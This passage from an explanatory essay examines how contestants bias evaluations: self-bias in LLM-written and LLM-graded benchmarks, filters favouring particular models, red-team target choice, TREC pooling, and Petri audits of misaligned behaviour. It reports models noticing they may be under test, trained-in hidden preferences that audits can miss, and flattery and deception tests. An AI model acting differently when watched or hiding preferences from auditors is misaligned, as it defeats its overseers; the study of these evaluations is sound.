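By this measure, STAR's attacks were no more varied than the others, but they were concentrated where the researchers wanted them, which is the method's purpose. The comparison doesn't show how much drift changes a success rate, because the researchers used existing data and didn't randomly assign testers to follow STAR's instructions or choose freely.

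The last column shows that when targets are assigned, testers miss failures nobody thought to list. Almost half of the conversations that users flagged fell into two themes that STAR's testers hardly touched. This gap probably overstates the danger they missed, since users may flag a reply just because it is useless, and the testers couldn't upload files. Still, STAR can't reveal much about harms outside its list. Random assignment kept the testers from choosing easy targets, but the developer, Google, still decided which targets were possible, because the list came from its own safety policy.

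Letting testers choose freely doesn't guarantee broad coverage either, as the table shows. Anthropic trained its models partly on computer code, but none of the 324 workers tried to get harmful code from them. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the workers' data. But reviewers often had to label the workers' attacks "Other," which suggests that a fixed list of topics would have excluded some of those attacks.

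Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of known harms with open-ended exploration. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts could treat assigned instructions as starting points, because strict instructions may keep them from using what they know. Language models can also carry out attacks across a long list, though whoever writes the list still limits what the models look for.

If organisers combine the two approaches, they should report the results separately. Suppose a tester succeeds in 22 of 80 assigned attempts, split evenly between easy and hard targets, and in 15 of 20 attempts on targets the tester chose. The 27.5% success rate on assigned attempts can be compared with another tester's rate on the same assignment. Pooling all 100 attempts would raise the rate to 37%, and the extra 9.5 points would come from the tester's choice of targets. The 15 successes on chosen targets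 are more useful as a list of weaknesses to fix and to include in the next round of assigned targets.

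## Tests written by the language models they evaluate

A language model can write thousands of test questions quickly and cheaply. Researchers have used models to write forecasting questions, for example, and models are especially useful for languages that have few tests. But the models good enough to write a test are often the ones researchers want to compare.

A model can write a test's items, answer them for a score, and grade the answers. Writing affects which items are in the test, and grading affects the score on each one. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a test it wrote or graded.

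### One model in all three roles

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured self-bias in translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language in Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish. All three models then translated every text into English, and each graded the translations of the texts it had written. Four of the five researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini.

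For each text, the researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, and then averaged the ranks. They defined self-bias as:

self-bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative number means that a model ranks itself more favourably than the others rank it. These are the averages over the four languages:

| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
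|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Claude's self-bias, for example, is 1.123 minus the average of 1.564 and 1.782, or −0.55. With three models, ranks run from 1 to 3, so Claude ranked about half a place higher on its own test than it did on average on the other two. This was enough to move it from last on both of the other tests to first on its own.

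Every model ranked first on the test it had written. Gemini may have been the best of them, because on each of the other two tests it lost only to the model that had written the test.

To separate writing from grading, Xu and colleagues had an independent translation-scoring program grade the translations instead. They also had the models grade translations of texts that people had written:

| The model's role, besides translating | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
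|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writing and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Grading only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

GPT-4.1 got most of its advantage just from writing the items, while Claude had little advantage until it also graded the answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound each other. The last row makes this less clear, because Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves more when they only graded than when they did both. They caution that this row isn't directly comparable with the others, since the texts were different. But it shows that having people write the items isn't enough to prevent bias if one of the contestants grades the answers.

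The one exception to the pattern was Gemini on Kurdish, where its self-bias was 0.005, or practically zero, compared with −0.591 on Bemba. The researchers suggest that models have seen more Kurdish than Bemba, Luo or Aymara, and so write it with more variety. The other two models' results fit this explanation, since both also had their smallest self-bias on Kurdish, at −0.150 for GPT-4.1 and −0.425 for Claude.

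### Why the models did better on their own texts

One possible cause is that models avoid texts they can't translate. The researchers' instructions asked for each text together with a reference translation, which could have steered a model toward texts it could translate. When they asked for the text alone, the translations got worse. On a scale where lower is better, the score for Gemini's Bemba texts rose from 2.73 to 8.49, though Claude's rose only from 3.89 to 4.07.

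But this can't be the main cause. When the models wrote Bemba texts without translations, self-bias was −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude. GPT-4.1 and Claude had more self-bias than before.

Xu and colleagues put more weight on another cause, each model's tendency to repeat its own phrasing. They asked for varied topics, styles and lengths, but each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. Words were also repeated within single texts. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the same word dozens of times. About 22% of Gemini's Aymara and Bemba texts had heavy repetition of this kind, as did 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

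A model may handle its own habits better than other models do, but there is little direct evidence for this. Gemini wrote 89 looping texts. Going by the published percentages, its own translations removed the repetition from about 12 of them, GPT-4.1's from about 8 and Claude's from about 5. GPT-4.1 had no clear advantage on its own looping texts, but there were only 23 of them. Claude had the largest self-bias but never looped, so looping can't explain its bias.

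There is better evidence that self-bias depends on how well the models write the language. When the models wrote English texts and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was between −0.15 and 0.14, with no consistent direction. All three models write varied English, so their texts have fewer repeated patterns that could give an advantage to the model that wrote them.

### A partial remedy

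If repetitive texts cause self-bias, choosing more varied ones should reduce it. Xu and colleagues took each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba and kept the 50 that least resembled the model's other texts. They compared these with 50 texts chosen at random:

| Role and texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, random texts | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writing only, most varied texts | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
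| Writing and grading, random texts | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writing and grading, most varied texts | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The remedy helped when the models only wrote the texts. When they also graded the translations, it helped Gemini but made almost no difference to the other two. This makes sense because changing the texts does little to correct a grader's bias toward its own translations. The remedy also requires four times as many texts as the test uses.

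The researchers then tried a different task, based on Chatbot Arena, in which the models wrote chat prompts, answered them and graded the answers. The prompts didn't come from real users, and some were odd, such as "what unseen current shapes the City's final line?" Self-bias was again larger in Bemba, at −0.385 for Gemini and −0.180 for Claude, and close to zero for both in English and Korean. GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in all three languages, although Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero overall. Writing a language well therefore doesn't always remove self-bias.

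### How far the result extends

The study mostly covers languages that the models write badly. For Chinese, the researchers found too little difference between the models to measure self-bias well. On Gemini's Chinese-to-English translation test, Gemini scored 6.000 out of 6 and the other two models both scored 5.998.

The formula also uses the other models' rankings in place of the truth, and those models favour themselves too. Suppose three equally good models each put themselves first and rank the other two in random order. Each has an average rank of 1 on its own test and 2.5 on the others, so its self-bias is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. A fair test would give each an average rank of 2, so each model has raised itself by only one place. The other half place of measured bias comes from its rivals putting themselves first. Rankings by people would avoid this problem, but Xu and colleagues note that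 they are hard to get for these languages.

Self-bias matters less when the model that writes the test isn't one of those being ranked. When the same three models wrote and graded Bemba tests for three weaker models (Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3-32B), all three tests ranked the weaker models in the same order. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, but Gemini's test gave Gemma an average rank of 1.125, between the 1.110 and 1.160 it got on the other two tests. The three weaker models were also far apart in quality, which makes it easier for tests to agree.

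Three models are a small sample, and larger studies of grading have had more mixed results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports on 20 models that compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, although an earlier Claude model had favoured itself in the translation study.

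In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models graded answers to health questions against a list of criteria. A small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or related models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes how to distinguish favouritism from good work in medical answers by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it.

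### When the model also writes the answer key

Unlike translations, many test questions have a single right answer, and a model that writes such questions usually writes the answer key too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *SILENCER* with seven models much weaker than today's, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared each model's results on its own test with its results on a test made by people.

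Model-written tests may be easier or harder than human ones, so the researchers used relative scores. They divided a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human test

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on the human test, where they also average 50%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. A positive self-bias means the model has an advantage, the opposite of the convention in the translation study.

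Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time:

| Possible cause | How they measured it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions with the model's answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and with a new key | 0.025 | 0.008 |
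| Writing style | Human questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The answer key mattered most. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and gets the answers to 12 of them wrong. If it gives the same answers when it takes the test, it scores 100%, while another model that answers every question correctly scores 88%. Errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam also lowered strong models' scores, but none of the models being tested had written that key.

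The selection effect, which here comes from choosing the questions, was much smaller. It may be larger in less controlled settings, because the researchers had the models write questions for particular subtasks, such as algebra. They also used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human experts to reword the questions and write the new answer key, so the measurement depends on o3-mini being right.

The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline because some of the models had probably seen them during training. That would have raised those models' scores on those tests and made their self-bias look too small.

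### Sharing the writing among several models

Yuan and colleagues also developed a remedy, Silencer, in which several models make the test together:

1. The models pool their ideas for topics.
2. They reword one another's questions.
3. Each model reconsiders its answer key after seeing how the others answered.
4. The researchers combine the models' questions into one test, taking more from models whose results agree with those of the combined test.

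This reduced self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01, averaged over three tasks (the third was common-sense reasoning) and two ways of writing questions. The correlation between the models' scores on the generated tests and on the human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Combining questions from different models reduced self-bias the most. In mathematics, with the main method of writing questions, the first three steps reduced it only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining equal numbers of questions from each model then reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the shares reduced it to 0.014. If seven models each write a seventh of the test, each model's advantage applies to only a seventh of the questions. The results fit this explanation, since self-bias after an equal split was 0.031 with three models writing questions and 0.008 with seven.

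Adjusting the shares gives more questions to the models that agree with the group, so it would not correct a bias common to most of the models.

### Filters that remove a model's failures

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that chosen models got wrong. Some researchers have instead kept questions that chosen models answered well, which makes those models look better.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether extra training would make a model misbehave. To measure misbehaviour, they needed 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, for each of 16 faults, such as flattery or deception. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option is to praise the idea.

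GPT-4o wrote the questions, and GPT-5.4 rejected any that were ambiguous, badly formed or unrealistic. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each remaining question ten times. The researchers dropped a question if any of the three models chose the misaligned option more than 20% of the time.

The way this test was built therefore makes those three models look well behaved. Suppose one of them always picks the flattering answer on 15 of 100 draft questions and never on the rest. The filter removes those 15, and the model's measured rate of flattery falls from 15% to zero. With only ten answers per question, the filter misses some questions. A question on which a model picks the misaligned option 30% of the time has about a 38% chance of passing the check on that model's answers, but at 50% the chance falls to about 5%.

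Chen and colleagues added the filter because they took such failures as strong evidence that a question was ambiguous. This is reasonable for their purpose, because none of the three models was among the 17 they tested, and they were comparing each model's answers before and after extra training. A question that well-behaved models normally answer well can still show whether the training made a model's answers worse.

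Using the same questions to compare GPT-5.4 with a model that wasn't used in the filter would be unfair. The filter also doesn't distinguish an ambiguous question from a real fault in one of the three models. If all three tend to flatter users in some subtle way, the filter removes the questions that would reveal this.

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter on physics problems in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*. Gemini models wrote the problems, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-5 could also solve. GPT-5 had to solve the easier sets in one attempt and the hardest in at least one of three. The filter kept 2,829 of the 3,699 problems that had passed a quality check.

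This filter tends to remove wrong answers from the answer key, the opposite of the effect of the filter for Humanity's Last Exam. If Gemini's answer is wrong, GPT-5 will probably give a different one, and the filter drops the problem. But it also removes sound problems that GPT-5 can't solve, so GPT-5 should get a very high score on the rest. Woodward and colleagues acknowledge that their methods probably favour Gemini and GPT models. They made the problems to train small models from other families, not to serve as a benchmark.

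### Safety tests written by models

Researchers have used models to write tests of behaviour since at least 2022, when Perez, Ringer and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Later researchers cite it among the evidence that training on human ratings can teach models to agree with users instead of telling them the truth.

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test of the same fault, added misleading suggestions to existing benchmarks to see whether models would follow them. On Humanity's Last Exam, each model wrote the hints that were meant to mislead it. GPT 5.5's score then fell by 15.9% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's by 6.3%. These drops are hard to compare, because a model that writes unconvincing hints will look harder to mislead.

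Other parts of the study allow a rough comparison, and they show no consistent sign that a model resists its own hints better or worse than other models do. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the hints for all five models, and its own score fell the least, by 9.2%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it wrote the hints for itself, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. Its score fell by 34.4%, compared with 24.2% for GPT and 9.1% for Claude.

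Automated auditing tools give models much more freedom. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at a company. An auditor model then writes most of the test as it runs, playing the other people and the software in the scene and improvising as the tested model responds. A judge model reads the conversation and scores it for faults such as deception.

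Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models in 111 situations, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic didn't name the auditor or the judge in its announcement, which refers readers to a technical report. It called the results very provisional and said that using current AI systems as auditors limits what the tests can find. It also warned that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which makes its score harder to compare.

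### When the auditor and the tested model are related

An auditor from the same family as the tested model could make a test too easy even without trying to protect it. If both models share a blind spot, the auditor may not test for it, and a related judge may not flag the resulting errors. But an auditor might also be better at finding the weaknesses of a model that resembles it.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used models from several companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every tested model in 181 situations. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every conversation, which gave 1,086 scores per tested model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall.

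This arrangement reduces the influence of any one family, but doesn't treat all companies alike. For a Claude or GPT model, two thirds of the scores involved a model from the same family as auditor, judge or both. The share was one third for a Gemini model and zero for Grok 4, from xAI. A biased judge would have a fairly small effect. If one judge scored models from its own family 0.03 too low, where lower is better, their average over the three judges would fall by 0.01. A biased auditor would have more influence, because each auditor conducted half the conversations.

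The main results are averages over both auditors and all three judges, so they don't show whether model family made a difference, though the same data could. Suppose Claude models scored 0.10 and GPT models 0.14 with Claude as the auditor, and both scored 0.13 with GPT as the auditor. One auditor may be tougher than the other, but that would affect both families. The change in the gap between the families, from 0.04 to zero, would be evidence that each auditor was easier on models from its own family or harder on models from the other.

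*CAREBench* (2026), a test of whether models give responses that are unsafe for children, used some of the tested models as judges. The researchers checked whether each judge reported fewer failures for models from its own family than for others, which would suggest favouritism, and found no strong pattern of this kind.

Some evidence from outside safety testing suggests that related models are worse at catching each other's mistakes. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested models on factual questions with misleading cues, such as an appeal to a false authority. When the cue was a false authority, a Qwen model's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.0% if a model from its own family checked its answers. A checker from another family did better on three of the four kinds of cue.

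The choice of situations can also favour or penalise a family of models. Anthropic recommends testing draft situations on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If people keep the situations where that model misbehaves, the set may focus on weaknesses that newer Claude models still have, which would count against Anthropic. Anthropic also says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the share of situations that could bring out a given fault is "largely arbitrary."

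Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and says it did so in order that people will see the results as neutral. But whoever runs an audit can still choose the situations, the auditor and the judge.

Those choices can determine what an audit finds. *Distill to Detect* (2026) trained hidden preferences into models and tested whether Petri could detect them. The paper replaced Petri's standard situations and scoring, which are designed to detect misaligned behaviour and would have missed many of these preferences. It also used Claude Haiku 4.5 as both auditor and judge, so any preference that Haiku failed to probe or recognise would have gone unreported.

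## Safeguards compared, from separate authors to rescoring

Organisers have dealt with the influence of the evaluated parties in very different ways:

| Case | Who influenced the test | How | Evidence of an effect | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams with optional questions | Students | Choosing what to answer | Most students gained a little, some lost | Compulsory questions, score adjustments |
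| Forecasting tournaments | Forecasters | Skipping questions | No gain in one experiment with novices | Crowd forecasts or zero points for skipped questions |
| ACX/Metaculus contest | Readers, who may also compete | Proposing questions | Nobody has reported a test | Those who make the final selection can't win prizes |
| ACE | IARPA, which had no team | Apparently writing the questions | Teams had no known influence | One list for every team |
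| SAT Competition 2020 | Solver teams | Supplying problems | No visible advantage for two leading teams | Cap per author, random draws |
| VNN-COMP 2025 | Verifier teams | Proposing benchmarks and voting | Weak signs of an advantage for three tools | Locked tool settings |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Models from three companies | Adversarial filtering | No direct measurement | Expert review, private questions |
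| FrontierMath | OpenAI | Paying for the problems and seeing most solutions | Inconclusive comparisons | Holdout set, later disclosure |
| Chatbot Arena | AI developers | Publishing the best of several private variants | A 17-point gap between identical copies | Provisional ratings |
| Red teaming | Testers and developers | Choosing targets or limiting the scope | No randomised comparison | Assigned targets |
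| Tests written by models | The tested models | Writing and grading | 0.26 to 0.55 of a rank in translation | Several models share the writing |

Of these, ACE came closest to held-out authorship, in which people who are not scored and have no stake in the result write all the items. Most other organisers let the evaluated parties keep some influence and tried to limit it or correct for it.

### Who counts as independent

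It is easy to check that an author isn't competing, but harder to rule out that they have a stake in the results, because that stake may be a salary, shares or the hope of a future job.

The most detailed rules come from proposals for auditing AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditors who check companies' safety claims, but most would also suit people who write test questions. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any they own. People who move between an auditor and a company, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period. If a long one would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could still do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor.

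Income from a client is harder to regulate. Other industries commonly limit what one client pays to 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's annual fees. An evaluator paid equally by six AI companies would get about 17% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few leading companies.

The hope of future work can influence an evaluator as much as current pay. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that an outside evaluator who depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable results. The forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that no evaluator should depend on a single funder or give AI companies seats on its board. An organiser can also pay question writers a fixed fee in advance and bar them from working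 for any contestant for a year or so after the results.

Pay can give question writers a stake in the results even if no contestant provides the money. Humanity's Last Exam awarded prizes only for questions that certain models missed, so its question writers benefited when those models failed. A fixed fee for each sound question avoids this, provided that whoever judges soundness doesn't know how the contestants answered.

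If an independent author drafts questions with a language model that is also a contestant, some of the model's tendencies may end up in the test. The organiser could ban the use of contestants' models for drafting, or at least require authors to say which model they used for each item.

### Timing, secrecy and ownership

An organiser should appoint the authors before knowing who will compete. Otherwise, an organiser who knows the authors' habits can decide the result by choosing among them, without writing any questions. In the first example, one contestant is strong in topic X and the other in topic Y. An author who writes four X items for every Y item gives the first contestant a 36-point lead, and an author with the opposite habit gives the second the same lead. Drawing the authors by lot from a list of qualified people prevents the organiser from picking one who favours a particular contestant.

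Question authors need to know the subject and roughly how hard the test should be, but not who the contestants are. They shouldn't see the contestants' answers while writing. They also shouldn't check the difficulty by running a contestant's system, because that can turn into adversarial filtering. Using a system that isn't competing is better, though it may share weaknesses with newer systems from the same developer.

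This secrecy isn't always possible. In a small field, an author can guess who will enter. Thurnherr and colleagues also point out that some AI tests require repeated work with one model to find out what it can do. People who write such tests can't avoid seeing that model's answers, but an organiser can give them equal time with every model in the comparison.

Whoever owns the items decides who may see them, reject them or stop their publication. OpenAI, for example, owned the FrontierMath problems. To keep contestants from having this control, the organiser or the authors should own the items, and a contestant who helps pay for them should get no veto and no early copy.

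Even then, an AI company usually receives the questions during the test, because its model runs on computers it controls. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest planting "canary" data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test.

### What independent authors cost

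The biggest drawback of using separate authors is the loss of expertise. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, much of the knowledge and data needed to write AI evaluations is in private companies. Government institutes can offer more independence and work with classified information, but they need a lot of public money to do so. Thurnherr and colleagues add that it is easy to overestimate how often authors need a security clearance. For example, many tests of biological risk can cover harmless skills such as troubleshooting a laboratory method.

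Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that so many AI experts own shares in AI companies that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. A compromise for question writing is to let experts with a conflict of interest check questions for mistakes, while an independent author decides what to do about each complaint. If the experts could delete questions themselves, they could remove the ones their own company's model gets wrong.

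Outsiders may also write less realistic problems, because they don't see what goes wrong in daily use. But contestants' problems aren't always realistic either. At the 2025 seminar for organisers of solver competitions, a panel said that problem sets often come from areas where current tools already do well, or from a small group of contributors. According to Fichte and colleagues, the panel wanted the research community to recognise collecting good problems as a research contribution. That could attract outside authors who would otherwise get little credit.

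Finally, independent authors can accidentally favour one contestant because of their own tastes. Using several authors helps if their tastes differ. Suppose each author prefers one contestant by four to one, and is equally likely to prefer X or Y. With one author, the gap is 36 points in one direction or the other. With nine authors who each write a ninth of the test, the typical gap is 36/√9 = 12 points. If all nine trained in the same department and prefer X, the gap stays at 36.

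Organisers can look for such gaps before the test. At the same seminar, Kate Smith-Miles presented a method that places problems on a two-dimensional map according to their features. Empty areas of the map show which kinds of problem are missing, and software can generate problems to fill them.

### Leaving out a team's own items

If contestants do supply items, an organiser can recompute each team's score without the items it supplied. Suppose Teams A, B and C each supply 20 items, and every team answers all 60:

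| Team | A's items | B's items | C's items | Total | Score without own items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 | 10 | 38 | 20 of 40, or 50% |
| B | 11 | 12 | 12 | 35 | 23 of 40, or 57.5% |
| C | 10 | 11 | 13 | 34 | 21 of 40, or 52.5% |

A has the highest total but the lowest leave-own-items-out score. It solved 18 of its own items and only half of everyone else's.

The flaw is that each team's score now comes from a different set of items. A's score is based on the items from B and C, while B's is based on those from A and C. If A's items are unusually hard, they lower the scores of B and C but not A's own.

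Scoring each team only on its rivals' items gives teams a new way to gain an advantage. Suppose three equally good teams, A, B and C, supply 20 items each. Every team would solve 10 of any 20 ordinary items, but nobody can solve A's. A scores 50% on its rivals' items. B and C each solve none of A's items and 10 of the other team's, so they score 25%. If every team were scored on all the items, A would gain nothing by supplying impossible ones.

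### Estimating difficulty and the own-item bonus

The repair is to estimate three things together: how strong each team is, how easy each team's items are, and how much better each team does on its own items than those two figures would predict. For each set of 20 items:

items solved = average + team's strength + ease of the items + own-item bonus

The bonus applies only when a team answers its own items. In the example, the average is 10.67 and the estimates are:

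| Team | Strength | Ease of the items it supplied | Own-item bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.67 | 9 |
| B | +1 | +0.33 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +0.33 | 2 |

For A on its own items, this gives 10.67 − 1 − 0.67 + 9 = 18, which matches the result. Without the bonuses, the expected totals on all 60 items are 29 for A, 35 for B and 32 for C. The order is the same as in the leave-own-items-out scores, but A drops from 50% to 48% because its own items, which are slightly harder, now count.

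Readers can check the strengths by hand by comparing each pair of teams on the third team's items. B beats C by one on A's items, C beats A by one on B's items, and B beats A by two on C's items. In the earlier example with impossible items, the method would rate all three teams equal, because it would attribute the low scores to the difficulty of A's items.

The organiser needs to estimate a separate bonus for each team. If the organiser assumes that all teams have the same bonus, the estimate is 3.67 items and A comes first again. Every team answers one set of its own, so this subtracts the same number from each total and can't change their order.

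The method has other limits. With only two teams, no items are neutral, so the organiser has to add some from an outsider. A team can also supply items that its closest rival handles badly but other teams don't, and the rival's poor results will count as weakness. Small tests are unreliable too. If all results are independent, B's two-item lead over A has a standard error of about 2.6 items, so it could easily be due to chance. A's bonus of nine items has a standard error of about 3.5, so it is much stronger evidence that A does better on its own items.

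A large bonus doesn't prove that A did anything wrong. A may have seen its items before, or it may specialise in a kind of problem that the other teams didn't supply. An outside author could write 20 new items of the same kind. If A solves about 18 of those as well, it has a real skill, and the organiser has to decide how much that skill should count.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to measure whether language models favour their own answers when they act as judges. People and the models graded answers to 596 prompts from nine models that are now outdated. The formula adjusts for how generous each judge is and how good each answer is, then estimates how much the judge raises or lowers the grades of its own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded their own answers higher than the human grades would predict, while a small Llama model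 graded its own lower.

Without the human grades, a model that writes the best answers would look biased, and bias could go unnoticed in a model that writes poor ones. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also added a term for judges that favour models from the same family, and found such favouritism in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A competition could include a similar term for teams that share code or members.

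### How search researchers tested the problem

Search engine researchers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1990s. In the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), research groups submit ranked lists of documents for a set of search topics. Human assessors then judge which documents are relevant.

The assessors can't judge every document for every topic. The 1999 collection, TREC-8, had about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, which makes 26 million possible judgments. The organisers therefore used pooling. They took the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of the 129 submitted lists, and the assessors judged the resulting 86,830 combinations of topic and document without knowing which system had found which document. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

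The competing systems therefore influence the test. If only one system finds a relevant document, it gets credit because its list was in the pool. A later system that finds a different relevant document gets no credit if nobody has judged that document.

*How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) tested how much this mattered. For each contributing system, Zobel removed the relevant documents that only it had found, rescored it and compared the result with its official score. This shows roughly how the system would have done if it had not contributed. The average difference was 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3. Zobel concluded that the comparisons between systems seemed reliable, even though many relevant documents had probably gone unfound. According to a NIST summary, the extra relevant documents found in later checks were spread roughly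 evenly across systems, so systems outside the pool were not at a disadvantage.

Later versions of the test remove everything that only one research group found, because a group's systems tend to return similar documents. For the same reason, if two members of a team supply similar problems, the organiser should leave out both sets when calculating either member's leave-own-items-out score.

### When pooling fails

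The pool has to be large and varied. In 2005, one TREC entry built its searches from documents that assessors had judged relevant in an earlier collection, while most other entries relied more on the words in the topic's title. It found 405 relevant documents that no other entry had contributed to the pool. Without them, its score would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202. The collection was about twice as large as earlier ones, and documents containing the title words filled much of the pool.

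Zobel's test detected this problem only because one unusual system took part. If all the contributors miss the same things, removing one changes little and the test detects no problem.

A stronger check is to judge new documents. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) did this for TREC-8 in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, using neural retrieval systems of a kind that didn't exist in 1999. They also included 52 old lists that had not contributed to the original pool, because judging documents from only a few new systems could have favoured those systems. Assessors judged 3,842 more documents and found that 158 were relevant.

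This hardly changed the ranking. Voorhees and colleagues compared the old and new rankings of 134 lists using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.993 on one measure, so only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs changed order, and 0.999 on another. They attribute this stability to the size and variety of the original pool, which included searches people had done partly by hand.

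Smaller pools can do much worse. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated pools that took only the top 10 documents from each list. They built some pools from half of the older, word-matching systems and others from half of the neural systems, then compared the resulting rankings of neural systems with the ranking from the full pool:

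| Pool built from | Tau for the quality of the top 10 results | Tau for the position of the first relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Word-matching systems | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Neural systems | 0.84 | 0.64 |

When the pool came from word-matching systems, the second measure was useless for ranking neural systems. The type of system may not fully explain this, because the neural pools drew on 27 lists and the word-matching pools on only 11. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that the number of lists could have affected the results.

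*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) reports that NIST discourages using one TREC collection from 2021 because the number of documents had grown so much that pooling became biased.

One remedy is to expand the pool whenever a new system arrives. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, tried this with 11 search systems on four sets of documents. When they counted as irrelevant any document that only one family of systems had found, 19 pairs of systems swapped places in the ranking. They avoided these errors by having a language model, GPT-4.1, judge every new document each system added. This took about two thirds fewer judgments than evaluating each system separately, because no judgments were repeated.

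The judge, GPT-4.1, could introduce its own bias, since OpenAI also made one of the models used in the search systems. Nelson and colleagues repeated the judging on one set of documents with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models' judgments differed on 27% of the documents but produced similar rankings of the systems, with a correlation of 0.89 on the main measure.

Solver competitions could also expand their tests. When a new team submits problems, the organisers could run earlier solvers on them too, so that newcomers don't compete only on problems their predecessors chose.

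### Which part of the score each safeguard changes

The safeguards change different parts of the selection formula given at the start. In that formula, π is an item's chance of being in the test, s is the party's expected score on that item, and Cov(π, s) shows how strongly the choice of items favours that party. A comparison between two parties replaces s with d, the difference between their expected scores.

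| Safeguard | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out authorship | Cov(π, s), by removing the motive to favour a party | The authors' own tastes |
| Caps with random draws | Cov(π, s), by limiting each party's share of the test | The kind of item each party submits |
| Balanced authorship | Cov(π, d), if the parties' preferences cancel out | A disadvantage for anyone who supplied nothing |
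| Compulsory answering | π, which becomes the same for every party | Any bias in the common list |
| Holdout set | s, which loses any boost from seeing the items early | The mix of items |
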